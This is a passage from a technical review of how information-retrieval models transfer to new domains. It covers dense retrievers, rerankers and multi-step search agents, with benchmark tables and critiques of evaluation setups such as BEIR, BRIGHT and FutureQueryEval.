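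Not all of the improvement is transfer in the strict sense. Recent general-purpose retrievers are trained on dozens of datasets, and a leaderboard score may be labelled "zero-shot" even if the model was trained on that dataset's questions. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim et al., 2025) lists Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and CQADupStack among the datasets used to fine-tune GTE or the similar models it tests. On the other ten datasets, GTE (average 0.562) and NV-Embed-v2 (0.572) still lead BM25 (0.409). The paper does not test NV-Embed-v2, whose training data may overlap with some of those ten.

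Retrievers trained on MS MARCO alone are a cleaner test. SPLADE-v3 averages 0.508, ColBERTv2 0.490 and RepLLaMA, which starts from a 7-billion-parameter language model, 0.534. These scores are 15% to 25% above BM25, whereas the first ColBERT was 2.5% above it in 2021. Better training methods and larger starting models have therefore improved transfer even when the training dataset is the same.

A retriever's score on its source benchmark still poorly predicts its scores on others. For MS MARCO, Velev and Spitz report MRR@10, the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if none is in the top ten. Six dense retrievers score between 0.337 and 0.343 on it, but their BEIR averages range from 0.335 for SimLM to 0.535 for Jina Embeddings v3. SimLM may be an unfair case, since its MS MARCO score is well below the published one and the evaluation may have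 used a different version of the model. Without SimLM, the lowest BEIR average is 0.399.

Baselines also vary between evaluations. BM25 scores 0.753 on FEVER in Thakur and colleagues' evaluation and 0.651 in Velev and Spitz's, largely because Thakur and colleagues indexed titles and text as separate fields. A retriever scoring 0.70 would therefore beat only the lower baseline.

Instructions are the main new way to handle changes in what counts as relevant. Several recent retrievers accept, along with the question, a sentence describing what to look for, so in principle a user could ask for counter-arguments instead of similar arguments. FollowIR, one of the seven benchmarks, tests this by changing the instructions and measuring whether the rankings change accordingly. The score was negative for 22 of the 33 retrievers, including NV-Embed-v2. GritLM, which is also built on Mistral 7B, did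 much better on FollowIR and averaged 0.571 on BEIR. The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. KaLM-Embedding scored 0.09 lower on BEIR than its developers had reported, which Velev and Spitz attribute mostly to using one general prompt where the developers had written one for each dataset.

Rare entities remain a problem even for strong retrievers. In the PopQA results from Zhang and colleagues (2026), NV-Embed did worse than BM25 on questions about rare entities. Sciavolino and colleagues found the same pattern in DPR five years earlier.

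Combining retrievers can help, because different kinds fail on different questions. Velev and Spitz took the hardest 10% of queries for each retriever and measured the overlap between these sets as the number of queries in both divided by the number in either. Among general-purpose dense retrievers on MS MARCO the overlap was about 0.5, which means two of them share about two thirds of their hardest queries. The overlap between retrievers from different families was much lower, so adding BM25 or SPLADE-v3 to a dense retriever should help more than adding a second dense one, though Velev and Spitz did not test such combinations.

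Cost may also decide the choice. On BEIR, NV-Embed-v2 took 159 milliseconds per query and GTE 37, for a difference of 0.025 in nDCG@10.

### Adapting to a corpus without labels

A developer who has the target's documents but no labelled questions can generate training questions from them. This is no longer zero-shot transfer, but it gives an idea of how much a transferred retriever could still improve. In 2021, Thakur and colleagues tested a version of this method, GenQ, by fine-tuning TAS-B on questions that a language model had written for each target corpus. GenQ raised TAS-B's score from 0.481 to 0.619 on the specialized text of TREC-COVID, but lowered it from 0.463 to 0.358 on the Wikipedia text of Natural Questions, where TAS-B already worked well.

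GPL, a later method, uses a model trained on MS MARCO to write questions and adds a reranker that scores how well each question matches its passage. A bad question then gets a low score instead of counting as a correct example. Yüksel and Kamps ran GPL on BEIR and on LoTTE, a benchmark of questions about specialized topics from Stack Exchange forums.

| nDCG@10 × 100 | BM25 | Transferred from MS MARCO | Adapted with GPL |
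|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 14 datasets | 41.1 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| LoTTE, 12 test sets | 53.0 | 58.4 | 64.5 |
| LoTTE, science forum questions | 35.1 | 34.3 | 39.7 |

If the adapted retriever is a reasonable substitute for a reference retriever trained on the target benchmark, the relative transfer loss is about 10% on both benchmarks. The loss could be larger when measured against a reference trained on many real questions.

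Yüksel and Kamps compared the gains from two adaptation methods, GPL and InPars, with the properties of the questions each generated. More varied questions went with larger gains only for GPL, possibly because the InPars questions, written by GPT-3, were less varied and mostly began with "what". For both methods, gains were smaller when the questions resembled the source data. GPL also gained less on larger corpora, possibly because it generates about 250,000 questions whatever the corpus size, and so covers less of a large one. These are correlations over a few dozen datasets at most, and no experiment varied one property of the questions while holding the others fixed.

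### Detecting an unfamiliar corpus

Adapting a retriever takes time and computation, so it would help to know beforehand whether a new corpus needs it. GradNormIR, a method by Ko and colleagues, is meant to predict this from the documents alone, before there are any queries. It treats each document as a query and works in five steps.

1. It encodes the document and randomly zeroes 2% of the result.
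2. It takes the 8 nearest other documents as positives, and 4 similar documents for each positive as hard negatives.
3. It computes the contrastive loss and the gradient, the direction and amount by which training would change each of the retriever's weights.
4. It averages the size of the gradient over the 8 positives. A large value means that the retriever would have to change a lot to place this document consistently.
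5. It flags the document if the value exceeds a threshold set from 3,000 Natural Questions documents, which the retriever had trained on, and flags the corpus if more than half of its documents exceed it.

Ko and colleagues checked the flags against real questions from ten BEIR datasets, using four retrievers. They measured how often a document appeared in the top 100 for the questions it was relevant to. For the retriever BGE, this was 65.0% for flagged documents and 73.5% for all documents. The gap was 4 to 9 percentage points across the four retrievers. It was large on some datasets, such as DBPedia, where BGE found 31.5% of flagged documents and 59.7% of all documents. It was absent on others, such as SciFact, where BGE found every flagged document. The test corpora contained only documents with at least one relevant question, which makes retrieval easier than in a full collection.

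The method was more useful for choosing between retrievers. For each dataset, Ko and colleagues picked the retriever with the smallest share of flagged documents. Their pick was the best of the four retrievers on five of the ten datasets and close to the best on most of the others. Recall@100 averaged 77.5% for the chosen retrievers, compared with 78.1% for always choosing the best one and 74.3% for choices based on another detection method. In a simulation where the ten corpora arrived one after another, retraining only on the six flagged corpora gave better final results than retraining on all ten.

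Ko and colleagues give GradNormIR's lack of access to the questions as its main limitation. It can't detect a change in what counts as relevant, which is how Touché-2020 and ArguAna differ from MS MARCO. It would probably also miss DPR's failure on EntityQuestions, because DPR searched the same Wikipedia passages as before and only the questions were new.

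## Transfer of rerankers

A reranker only reorders the passages a retriever returns, so transferring it can mean changing the benchmark, the retriever, or both. Most transfer experiments change the benchmark and keep BM25 as the retriever. Recent results show that a reranker can also perform worse when only the retriever changes, even if the new retriever is better.

### How rerankers read

Most trained rerankers are cross-encoders, in which every token of the question and the passage draws on all the others, so the model can compare "Furset" in the question directly with "Furset" in the passage. MonoT5, built on the language model T5, answers "true" or "false" to whether the passage is relevant, and its score is the probability of "true". A general language model can do the same job from a prompt. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, score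 a passage d for a question q as

s(q, d) = P(yes | q, d) / (P(yes | q, d) + P(no | q, d))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the passage scores 0.75.

These rerankers are pointwise, meaning they judge one passage at a time. A pairwise reranker reads two passages and picks the more relevant one. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani et al., 2025) describes a passage's score as the number of comparisons it wins, with half a point for a tie. Comparing every pair of 100 candidates would take 4,950 comparisons, so developers usually run a sorting algorithm that skips most of them.

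A listwise reranker reads many passages at once and writes out an order, such as [2] > [3] > [1]. Long lists don't fit in one prompt, so the reranker orders one window of passages at a time, moving from the bottom of the list to the top. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses windows of 20 passages and steps of 10, which takes nine calls for 100 candidates. Because the windows overlap, a good passage near the bottom can move all the way to the top.

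### Size on the source and on new domains

In *No Parameter Left Behind*, Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues (2022) used rerankers trained on MS MARCO to reorder BM25's top 1,000 documents on the 18 other datasets of BEIR. The table compares them with two large dense retrievers, GTR and SGPT. The MS MARCO column gives MRR@10, and the others give nDCG@10.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | MS MARCO (source) | Mean of 18 targets | ArguAna | Touché-2020 |
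|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | – | 0.187 | 0.433 | 0.530 | 0.442 |
| MiniLM | reranker | 22 million | 0.390 | 0.489 | 0.502 | 0.281 |
| monoT5 | reranker | 60 million | 0.357 | 0.426 | 0.127 | 0.264 |
| monoT5 | reranker | 220 million | 0.381 | 0.478 | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| monoT5 | reranker | 3 billion | 0.398 | 0.532 | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| GTR | dense retriever | 4.8 billion | 0.388 | 0.458 | 0.540 | 0.256 |
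| SGPT | dense retriever | 5.8 billion | – | 0.490 | 0.514 | 0.254 |

Increasing monoT5 from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score by 4% on the source benchmark, MS MARCO, and by 11% on the targets. MiniLM, a distilled model trained to imitate a larger one, nearly matched the largest monoT5 on MS MARCO (0.390 to 0.398) but trailed it by 0.043 on the targets. Size isn't the only factor, though, because MiniLM also beat a monoT5 ten times its size on the targets.

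The largest monoT5 beat GTR on 16 of the 18 targets and SGPT on 12, although both dense retrievers have more parameters. The comparison somewhat favors the reranker, since it builds on BM25's candidates while each dense retriever searches alone. The reranker is also much slower, taking 14.6 seconds per question to rerank 1,000 documents. With only 50 documents it took 0.73 seconds and still averaged 0.515.

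All the rerankers did worse than BM25 on the two argument datasets, ArguAna and Touché-2020. On ArguAna, where the relevant document is a counter-argument, reranking with the smallest monoT5 lowered BM25's score from 0.530 to 0.127. A larger model recovered part of the loss but still ranked documents by the wrong definition of relevance.

Using a larger reranker didn't help on *BRIGHT* (2024) either. This benchmark has 12 sets of long questions from science forums, coding and mathematics, and the relevant document often supplies a concept or method the question needs without stating the answer. A MiniLM reranker trained on MS MARCO lowered the retriever's score there, and lowered it further as it reranked more documents. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested RankLLaMA, a larger reranker trained on MS MARCO, on a BM25 list with an nDCG@10 of 26.5 (on a 0–100 scale). Reranking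 lowered the score to 13.9 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.7 with the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of that loss may come from the setup, because BM25 searched with questions expanded by GPT-4o, while the rerankers saw only the originals.

### Why joint reading may transfer better

A dense retriever encodes each passage without the question, so it can lose the detail that the question asks about, as DPR did with birthplaces. A cross-encoder processes the question and passage together and keeps every word of both, so it can match a rare name that never appeared in training. Rosa and colleagues also suspect that GTR gained less from extra parameters because it encodes each text as 768 numbers at every model size.

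Joint reading doesn't guarantee good transfer, because the training loss also matters. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained 162 rerankers on MS MARCO, covering nine language models, six losses and three random starts. All of them read one passage at a time. Here "pointwise" and "pairwise" describe the loss. For a relevant passage with score s₊ and an irrelevant one with score s₋, two of the losses are

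pointwise: −log σ(s₊) − log(1 − σ(s₋))

pairwise (hinge): max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋))

where σ squashes a score into the range from 0 to 1. If s₊ is 5 and s₋ is 3, the order is right and the hinge loss is 0. The pointwise loss is about 3.1, because it wants the irrelevant passage's score to be low in absolute terms.

With the same training examples, switching from a pointwise to a hinge loss improved the language model ELECTRA only slightly on MS MARCO, the source benchmark, but more on other benchmarks. It raised nDCG@10 from 0.447 to 0.456 on MS MARCO, from 0.449 to 0.491 on 13 BEIR datasets, and from 0.394 to 0.468 on Robust04, a collection of news articles. Morand and colleagues think that comparing passages teaches a more transferable boundary than classifying each one. That makes sense, since ranking needs only the order of the passages to carry over, and the pointwise loss also teaches a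 score level fitted to MS MARCO.

### When the retriever changes

Weller and colleagues trained Rank1 to write out its reasoning about a question and a passage before answering "true" or "false". The training examples were MS MARCO pairs with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Rank1 did far better than RankLLaMA on BRIGHT. Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, ran the 7-billion-parameter Rank1 on candidates from three retrievers, including their own ReasonIR-8B, a dense retriever trained on machine-generated reasoning questions.

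The table gives averages over BRIGHT's 12 datasets. The retrievers used questions expanded by GPT-4, while the rerankers used the original questions. "Best possible" is the nDCG@10 of a perfect reranker given the same 100 candidates. QwenRerank prompts a general 32-billion-parameter language model, which was not trained for ranking, to score passages, and adds the BM25 score to break ties.

| Source of candidates | Recall@100 | Retriever's own nDCG@10 | Best possible | After Rank1 | After QwenRerank |
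|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 53.2 | 26.5 | 61.6 | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| GritLM | 53.2 | 23.4 | 61.5 | 24.2 | 35.8 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 61.6 | 29.9 | 71.8 | 26.1 | 36.8 |

Rank1 scored 1.4 points lower when it reranked documents from ReasonIR-8B than when it reranked those from BM25, even though ReasonIR-8B retrieved more relevant documents. That score was also 3.8 points below ReasonIR-8B's own ordering, so the system would have done better without a reranker. The benchmark and the reranker stayed the same, but the reranker's input changed, since BM25 and ReasonIR-8B share just 28.2% of their top 100 documents.

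Shao and colleagues hypothesize that Rank1 may have learned to reject the kinds of mistakes that BM25 and CoCondenser, a dense retriever, make, because most of the negatives (irrelevant passages) in its training data came from those two. ReasonIR-8B makes different mistakes. QwenRerank's results fit this hypothesis, because it had no such training and did slightly better on the better candidates. The GritLM results also fit. GritLM has the same recall as BM25 and nearly the same best possible score, but Rank1 did 3.3 points worse on GritLM's candidates than on BM25's. However, the two retrievers match only on average. On the biology questions, BM25 found 85% of the relevant documents and GritLM found 61%.

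Training negatives may not fully explain the 1.4-point loss, which is an average of very uneven results. Rank1 did worse with ReasonIR-8B's candidates on seven datasets and better on five, including a gain of 12.3 points on one set of theorem questions. Rank1's training negatives were also fairly varied. Weller and colleagues counted 154,000 from BM25 and CoCondenser, and another 96,000 that were passages a large reranker had ranked highly.

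The same failure appears in models with no ranking training. On BRIGHT's LeetCode questions, which ask for similar programming problems, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had the general language model gpt-oss-120b rerank lists from several retrievers. It scored 32.7 on a list from a general-purpose retriever combined with BM25, and 26.0 on a list from Diver, a much stronger retriever for these questions. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.1 to 20.6 on the same two lists. Training negatives can't explain these drops. A simpler explanation is that a stronger retriever's wrong answers look more like right ones, so any reranker finds them harder to reject.

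Missing labels could also contribute. On a set of web-search questions, Rank1 placed many passages in its top ten that no annotator had judged. When Weller and colleagues judged them, most were relevant, and the score of the 7-billion-parameter Rank1 model rose from 66.1 to 78.6. In BRIGHT, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found relevant documents whose duplicates had no label. Labeling those duplicates changed average scores after reranking by at most 0.5 points, though this check covers only exact duplicates.

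Other experiments on negatives gave mixed results. Morand and colleagues found that the simple hinge loss, with negatives from the retriever ColBERTv2, matched or beat rerankers trained to imitate a large language model, in one case by three points on new domains. But another loss did very badly with negatives from ColBERTv2's top 50, probably because many of them were actually relevant. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) replaced dense negatives with BM25 negatives, and scores changed by at most 0.6 points on 13 datasets. That method uses negatives only to choose which parts of a language model to read scores from, so this result is weak evidence about training. In *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a legal reranker was trained for several rounds on new negatives, and after every round it did worse than the original model on a separate benchmark,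 STARD.

To test the hypothesis properly, a researcher would train several copies of one reranker that differ only in which retriever supplied the negatives, then run each copy on candidates from each retriever. If Shao and colleagues are right, each copy should have an advantage on candidates from its own retriever. Every candidate list should contain the same relevant documents, so that only the irrelevant ones vary. Morand and colleagues changed the negatives but tested every reranker on candidates from only one retriever.

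### How much of the score belongs to the retriever

A better retriever also leaves less room for a reranker to improve the results. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that, averaged over BRIGHT, reranking with gpt-oss-120b raised the score of the weakest retriever's list by 15.9 points and the strongest's by 3.4, while Qwen3-8B lowered the strongest's by 1.2. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which adapts a search system to modern Greek, therefore compares each reranker with the retriever's own order as well as with other rerankers. Without that baseline, a developer may not notice that even the better of two rerankers fails to improve on the retriever's order.

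Whether a design choice helps can depend on the retriever too. Ghosh and Chatterjee re-tested a method that averages a language model's ordinary yes/no score for each passage with a second score, which the model gives by comparing the passage with a short summary of the top results. The averaging helped consistently on BM25's candidates, but with the dense retriever E5 it made no significant difference on seven of eight BEIR datasets.

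Some of a reranker's apparent skill comes from the order in which it receives the candidates. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) shuffled the candidates given to a model that sees them all together, and the model's scores fell on most test sets with 100 candidates. Another model gave the 100 candidates for a question only four or five different scores, so the retriever's order decided most of the ranking. Ties also affected QwenRerank, which scored 30.3 on ReasonIR-8B's candidates without a tie-breaker and 36.9 when Shao and colleagues mixed in the retriever's scores.

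### FutureQueryEval and the question of time

Rerankers built on language models may do well on old benchmarks partly because the models have already seen the questions. To test this, Abdallah and colleagues built FutureQueryEval, with 148 questions about events from April 2025 onward and 2,787 documents. They ran 22 reranking methods on BM25's top 100 candidates. They report that performance dropped by 5% to 15% compared with older benchmarks, with average drops of 8% for listwise methods, 12% for pointwise and 15% for pairwise. They interpret this as a temporal gap, meaning a loss caused by new content.

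The test sets differ in much more than date. BM25 scores can be used to check this, because BM25 cannot have memorized anything. The table compares nDCG@10 on FutureQueryEval with two older benchmarks. DL19 is a set of 43 web-search questions over MS MARCO's passages, and its BM25 score comes from *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025). The BEIR column is the mean over the eight BEIR datasets in Abdallah and colleagues' evaluation, with BM25 scores from Rosa and colleagues.

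| Method | Kind | DL19 | Eight BEIR datasets | FutureQueryEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | no reranking | 50.6 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | pointwise | 71.8 | 51.4 | 60.8 |
| RankZephyr, 7 billion | listwise | 74.2 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| RankGPT with Llama 3.1 8B | listwise | 58.5 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| ListT5, 3 billion | listwise | 71.8 | 53.0 | 9.7 |

BM25 scores 8% lower on FutureQueryEval than on DL19, which can only reflect a harder test set. MonoT5 scores 15% lower, so its lead over BM25 shrinks from 21.2 points to 14.3. This smaller lead is not clear evidence of a temporal effect, because monoT5's average lead is only 7.2 points on the BEIR datasets, which are all older than FutureQueryEval. MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankGPT also all score higher on FutureQueryEval than on the BEIR average, so whether there is a drop depends on which older benchmark is used as the reference.

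DL19 is also a poor reference for monoT5, which was trained on MS MARCO, the benchmark DL19 is built from. A fall in monoT5's score from DL19 to any other dataset is a source-to-target drop, and it would appear even if the other dataset's questions were not new.

The ranking of methods is no more reliable. ListT5 fell by 86% and a listwise reranker based on Mistral fell by 61%, so an 8% average for listwise methods must exclude them. EcoRank, the only pairwise method tested on FutureQueryEval, lost about 8% from DL19 in its larger version, not 15%.

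ListT5's score probably reflects a fault in the setup. It scored 9.7 on a list where BM25 had scored 46.4, so it moved most of the relevant documents to the bottom. In the same evaluation, three sizes of another reranker, InRanker, have exactly the same top-1 accuracy on Natural Questions, 15.90%, which is another sign of trouble. Such faults are easy to make. When Ghosh and Chatterjee first rebuilt a published reranker, the program ran without any error, but the reranker scored 0.24. Changing "Yes" and "No" to lowercase in the code that reads the model's answer raised the score to 0.55.

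To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need two sets of questions that differ only in date, collected with the same search engine, instructions and annotators, as Miller and colleagues did for different kinds of text. They could then test language models with different training cutoffs on both sets. If memory of old content helps, a model should lose accuracy only on questions from after its own cutoff, and BM25 should score about the same on both sets.

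## Transfer of multi-step retrievers and search agents

Many multi-hop questions need a second search that depends on what the first one found. After each search, a chain retriever encodes the question again together with the passages found so far. A search agent instead writes a new text query. In both cases, each step starts from the component's own earlier output, so a mistake on an unfamiliar benchmark carries over into later steps.

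### How a chain retriever searches

Let q be the question and e₁, …, e_(t−1) the passages found in earlier steps. A chain retriever joins them into one text, x_t, encodes it, and picks the closest passage it has not already found:

e_t = the passage d with the highest f(x_t) · h(d)

Here f is the question encoder and h is the passage encoder. For the Mother Love Bone question, x₁ is the question alone, and a good first step retrieves the band's article. The second input, x₂, is the question plus that article. Because the article mentions Andrew Wood, the vector for x₂ can be close to that of the article on *Return to Olympus*. The passage vectors never change, so every step can use the same index.

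Developers usually train a chain retriever by teacher forcing. MDR (2021), for example, was trained this way on HotpotQA. During training, the history (the passages found so far) contains only supporting passages, which the benchmark marks as necessary for the answer, and the retriever learns to find the next one. At test time, the history contains whatever the retriever found, right or wrong.

### How errors compound

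In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a chain retriever on MuSiQue by teacher forcing and ran it for four steps on each of 1,000 test questions. On four-hop questions, its retrieval history already contained a wrong passage in 19% of cases at the second step, 70% at the third and 89% at the fourth.

The first search in a chain finds a supporting passage 81% of the time. Only 37% of those chains (30 of 81) are still correct after the second search, and 37% of those (11 of 30) after the third.

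Across questions of all lengths, the retriever found another supporting passage 67% of the time when its history was clean and 28% of the time when its history contained a wrong passage. On four-hop questions alone, the rates were 57% and 19%.

The wrong passages cause only part of this difference, because a retriever makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from 1,358 histories with mistakes and reran the next step, which raised the success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%. (The starting rate is below 28%, probably because this set also includes steps beyond a question's number of hops.) The wrong passages therefore lowered the success rate by 11.3 points, which is about a quarter of the retriever's shortfall against clean histories, and the rest comes from harder questions.

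### Training on the retriever's own mistakes

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose on-policy state training, which trains the retriever on histories like those it will produce at test time. The training adapts DAgger, an imitation learning method, and starts from a general-purpose encoder with 0.6 billion parameters.

1. Before each pass over the training data, the current retriever runs four steps on each of 1,800 MuSiQue training questions. For the first pass, a teacher-forced retriever does this instead.
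2. The program saves every history that still lacks a supporting passage, including those with mistakes. It removes duplicates and samples about 2,350.
3. It adds about 2,350 correct histories, so the retriever also keeps practicing on chains it rarely gets right by itself.
4. It labels each history with the earliest supporting passage still missing.
5. It draws 15 negatives for each history from the 100 passages that the original encoder ranks highest for the same text.
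6. Training updates the question encoder with the contrastive loss described earlier for DPR. The loss leaves out any other missing supporting passages, so ranking one of them first carries no penalty.
7. The updated retriever produces new histories, and the next pass begins.

Suppose a question needs passages A, B, C and D, and the retriever has found A and an irrelevant passage X. Then B is the label, the loss excludes C and D, and X can serve as a negative. This needs no human labels beyond the list of supporting passages, which MuSiQue already provides.

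Qiu and colleagues checked what the retriever had learned by giving differently trained versions the same 3,403 histories. The table shows how often each version found a missing supporting passage at the next step.

| Wrong passages in the history | Teacher forcing | Own mistakes, collected once | Own mistakes, collected before every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
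| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

The new training made little difference when the history contained no mistakes, but it doubled the success rate after two or more. Across whole chains, C@5 (the share of questions with every supporting passage in the first five results) rose from 44.6% to 50.5%.

A method that takes less compute gave about half of that gain. Inserting random wrong passages into correct histories raised C@5 to 47.9%, and using the retriever's own mistakes, collected once, raised it to 48.4%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the half-point difference means little. Collecting new mistakes before every pass raised C@5 further, to 50.5%. This gain is more likely to be real, since C@5 had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs of the full method.

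### Longer chains than in training

Qiu and colleagues then tested the MuSiQue-trained retriever, without further training, on two benchmarks with longer chains. The chains in HotpotQA-Long start from the two Wikipedia pages behind a HotpotQA question and follow hyperlinks until they have three, four or five pages. For example, one question asks who voices the title character of the animated series that features Kuvira, and answering it requires the pages on Kuvira, *The Legend of Korra* and Korra. 2Wiki-Long has 227 chains of three to five hops, built from the facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 73 comparison questions that need six to eight passages. The 2Wiki-Long corpus has 220,000 passages and the HotpotQA-Long corpus has 554,812, compared with 11,656 for the MuSiQue test.

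The table gives C@10, the percentage of questions with every supporting passage in the first ten results. The original encoder and BM25 search once, using only the question. Q-RAG is a chain retriever trained with reinforcement learning, and Search-R1 is the 7-billion-parameter version of the search agent by Jin and colleagues.

| Retriever | Source benchmark | MuSiQue | HotpotQA-Long | 2Wiki-Long |
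|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original encoder | none of these | 27.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MDR | HotpotQA | 38.3 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Q-RAG | MuSiQue | 44.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 49.5 | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| On-policy state training | MuSiQue | 59.8 | 29.6 | 32.8 |

Before training, the encoder's C@10 was 1.0 on HotpotQA-Long and 2.0 on 2Wiki-Long. On-policy state training raised these scores to 29.6 and 32.8. The starting scores are low partly because Qiu and colleagues had removed questions whose last passage BM25 could find from the question alone. Most of the gain comes from learning to search in a chain at all, since teacher forcing reached 22.3 and 24.3 on the two benchmarks in single training runs, compared with 28.0 and 34.7 for on-policy state training. Scores on 2Wiki-Long vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of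 5.2 points.

No one has trained a retriever on HotpotQA-Long or 2Wiki-Long, so the transfer gap is unknown. Scores fall by 30 points from source to target on HotpotQA-Long and by 27 on 2Wiki-Long, but longer chains and larger corpora would probably lower the score of a retriever trained on the target too.

Q-RAG and the on-policy retriever were both trained on MuSiQue, but Q-RAG lost far more of its score. Its limit of four steps doesn't explain this, because three-page chains fit within that limit. Q-RAG completed only 12% of the three-page chains in HotpotQA-Long, while the on-policy retriever completed 57%. MDR searches only twice, so it can rarely complete a long chain, but its first five results on HotpotQA-Long contained slightly more of the supporting passages than any other retriever's (51.0%, against 49.6% for on-policy state training).

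Search-R1 leads on 2Wiki-Long only because of the three-hop chains. It completed 65% of them, compared with 56% for the on-policy retriever, but it completed none of the longer chains or comparisons. Qiu and colleagues note that the three-hop chains are the closest to the two-hop questions in Search-R1's training. They limited it to its default of four searches with three passages each, which is too few for most of the comparison questions.

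Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA, so HotpotQA-Long is also a less strict test for it than for the retrievers trained on MuSiQue. HotpotQA-Long includes questions from both the training and validation parts of HotpotQA, so Search-R1 and MDR may have trained on questions about the same pairs of pages. MuSiQue instead favors Q-RAG and the on-policy retriever, which were trained on it.

The choice of k also affects the comparison. Search-R1's C@5 is only 3.3 on HotpotQA-Long and 6.0 on 2Wiki-Long, compared with 20.8 and 27.7 for on-policy state training. Qiu and colleagues ranked Search-R1's passages in the order it found them, and it retrieves three at a time, so its first two searches fill the top five places. C@10 is therefore the fairer comparison for an agent that searches this way.

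### How a search agent learns

Most recent search agents learn from a reward like Search-R1's, 1 for an exactly matching answer and 0 for any other, through GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts each question several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r_i is its reward. If one of four attempts is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the correct attempt more likely, including any useless queries, and everything it wrote in the others less likely.

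If an agent's K attempts at a question all succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on training. For an agent that answers correctly with probability p, this happens with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K, which is 66% at p = 0.1 and K = 4. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) returns such questions to the training pool, because a question that is too hard early in training may be useful later.

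A reward for the final answer doesn't necessarily teach an agent to search well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent this way and found that in 23% of its attempts it repeated a query, wrote an invalid one or didn't search at all. The agent retrieved the answer in 43% of those attempts and 64% of the others, though hard questions may cause both the faults and the failures. When they rewarded the agent first for retrieving the answer, and only later for giving it, faulty attempts fell to 7%.

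Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested query writing more directly. At each step of a trained agent's search, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. Training with Search-R1's exact-match reward did not improve the agent's queries, which retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. The agent did learn to look in new places, and retrieved fewer documents that it had already found (4.2% against 7.9%).

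### The seven-benchmark test

To test a search agent, researchers usually train it on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then test it on questions from those two benchmarks and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. They call the first two "in-domain" and the other five "out-of-domain". The table shows the exact match scores that Wang and colleagues reported for a 7-billion-parameter model.

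| Benchmark | In training? | No search | One search, untrained | Search-R1 | Search-R1's gain over one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | yes | 13.4 | 34.9 | 42.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 38.6 | 8.7 |
| TriviaQA | no | 40.8 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 3.8 |
| PopQA | no | 14.0 | 39.2 | 42.7 | 3.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | no | 25.0 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| MuSiQue | no | 3.1 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
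| Bamboogle | no | 12.0 | 20.8 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

Search-R1 scores highest on TriviaQA, a benchmark it never trained on, at 19 points above its score on Natural Questions. This gap reflects the questions more than transfer, because the same model without search already answers 40.8% of TriviaQA questions but only 13.4% of Natural Questions. It seems to know many of the trivia answers from pretraining.

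Search-R1's gain over a single search is a better guide to transfer. The gain on the two single-hop targets is about half the gain on Natural Questions, which is also single-hop. The gains are larger on the three multi-hop targets, partly because those questions need more than one search and Search-R1 can search again. That ability isn't enough by itself, though. Search-o1, which is prompted but not trained to search repeatedly, scored 29.6 on Bamboogle and 5.8 on MuSiQue.

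This test can't measure a transfer gap, because it has no reference model trained on any of the five target benchmarks. The shift is also mild. Every benchmark uses the same 2018 Wikipedia corpus and the same retriever (E5), returns three passages per search, and expects short answers. Only the questions change, and the agent has already trained on single-hop questions from Natural Questions and two-hop questions from HotpotQA.

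Agents that never trained on benchmark questions do almost as well as those that did. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write questions by searching Wikipedia and another to answer them. The question writer got the highest reward when only one of the answering agent's attempts succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter answering agent scored 40.6 on Natural Questions and 36.2 on HotpotQA, compared with 39.7 and 38.0 for Search-R1 in the same evaluation.

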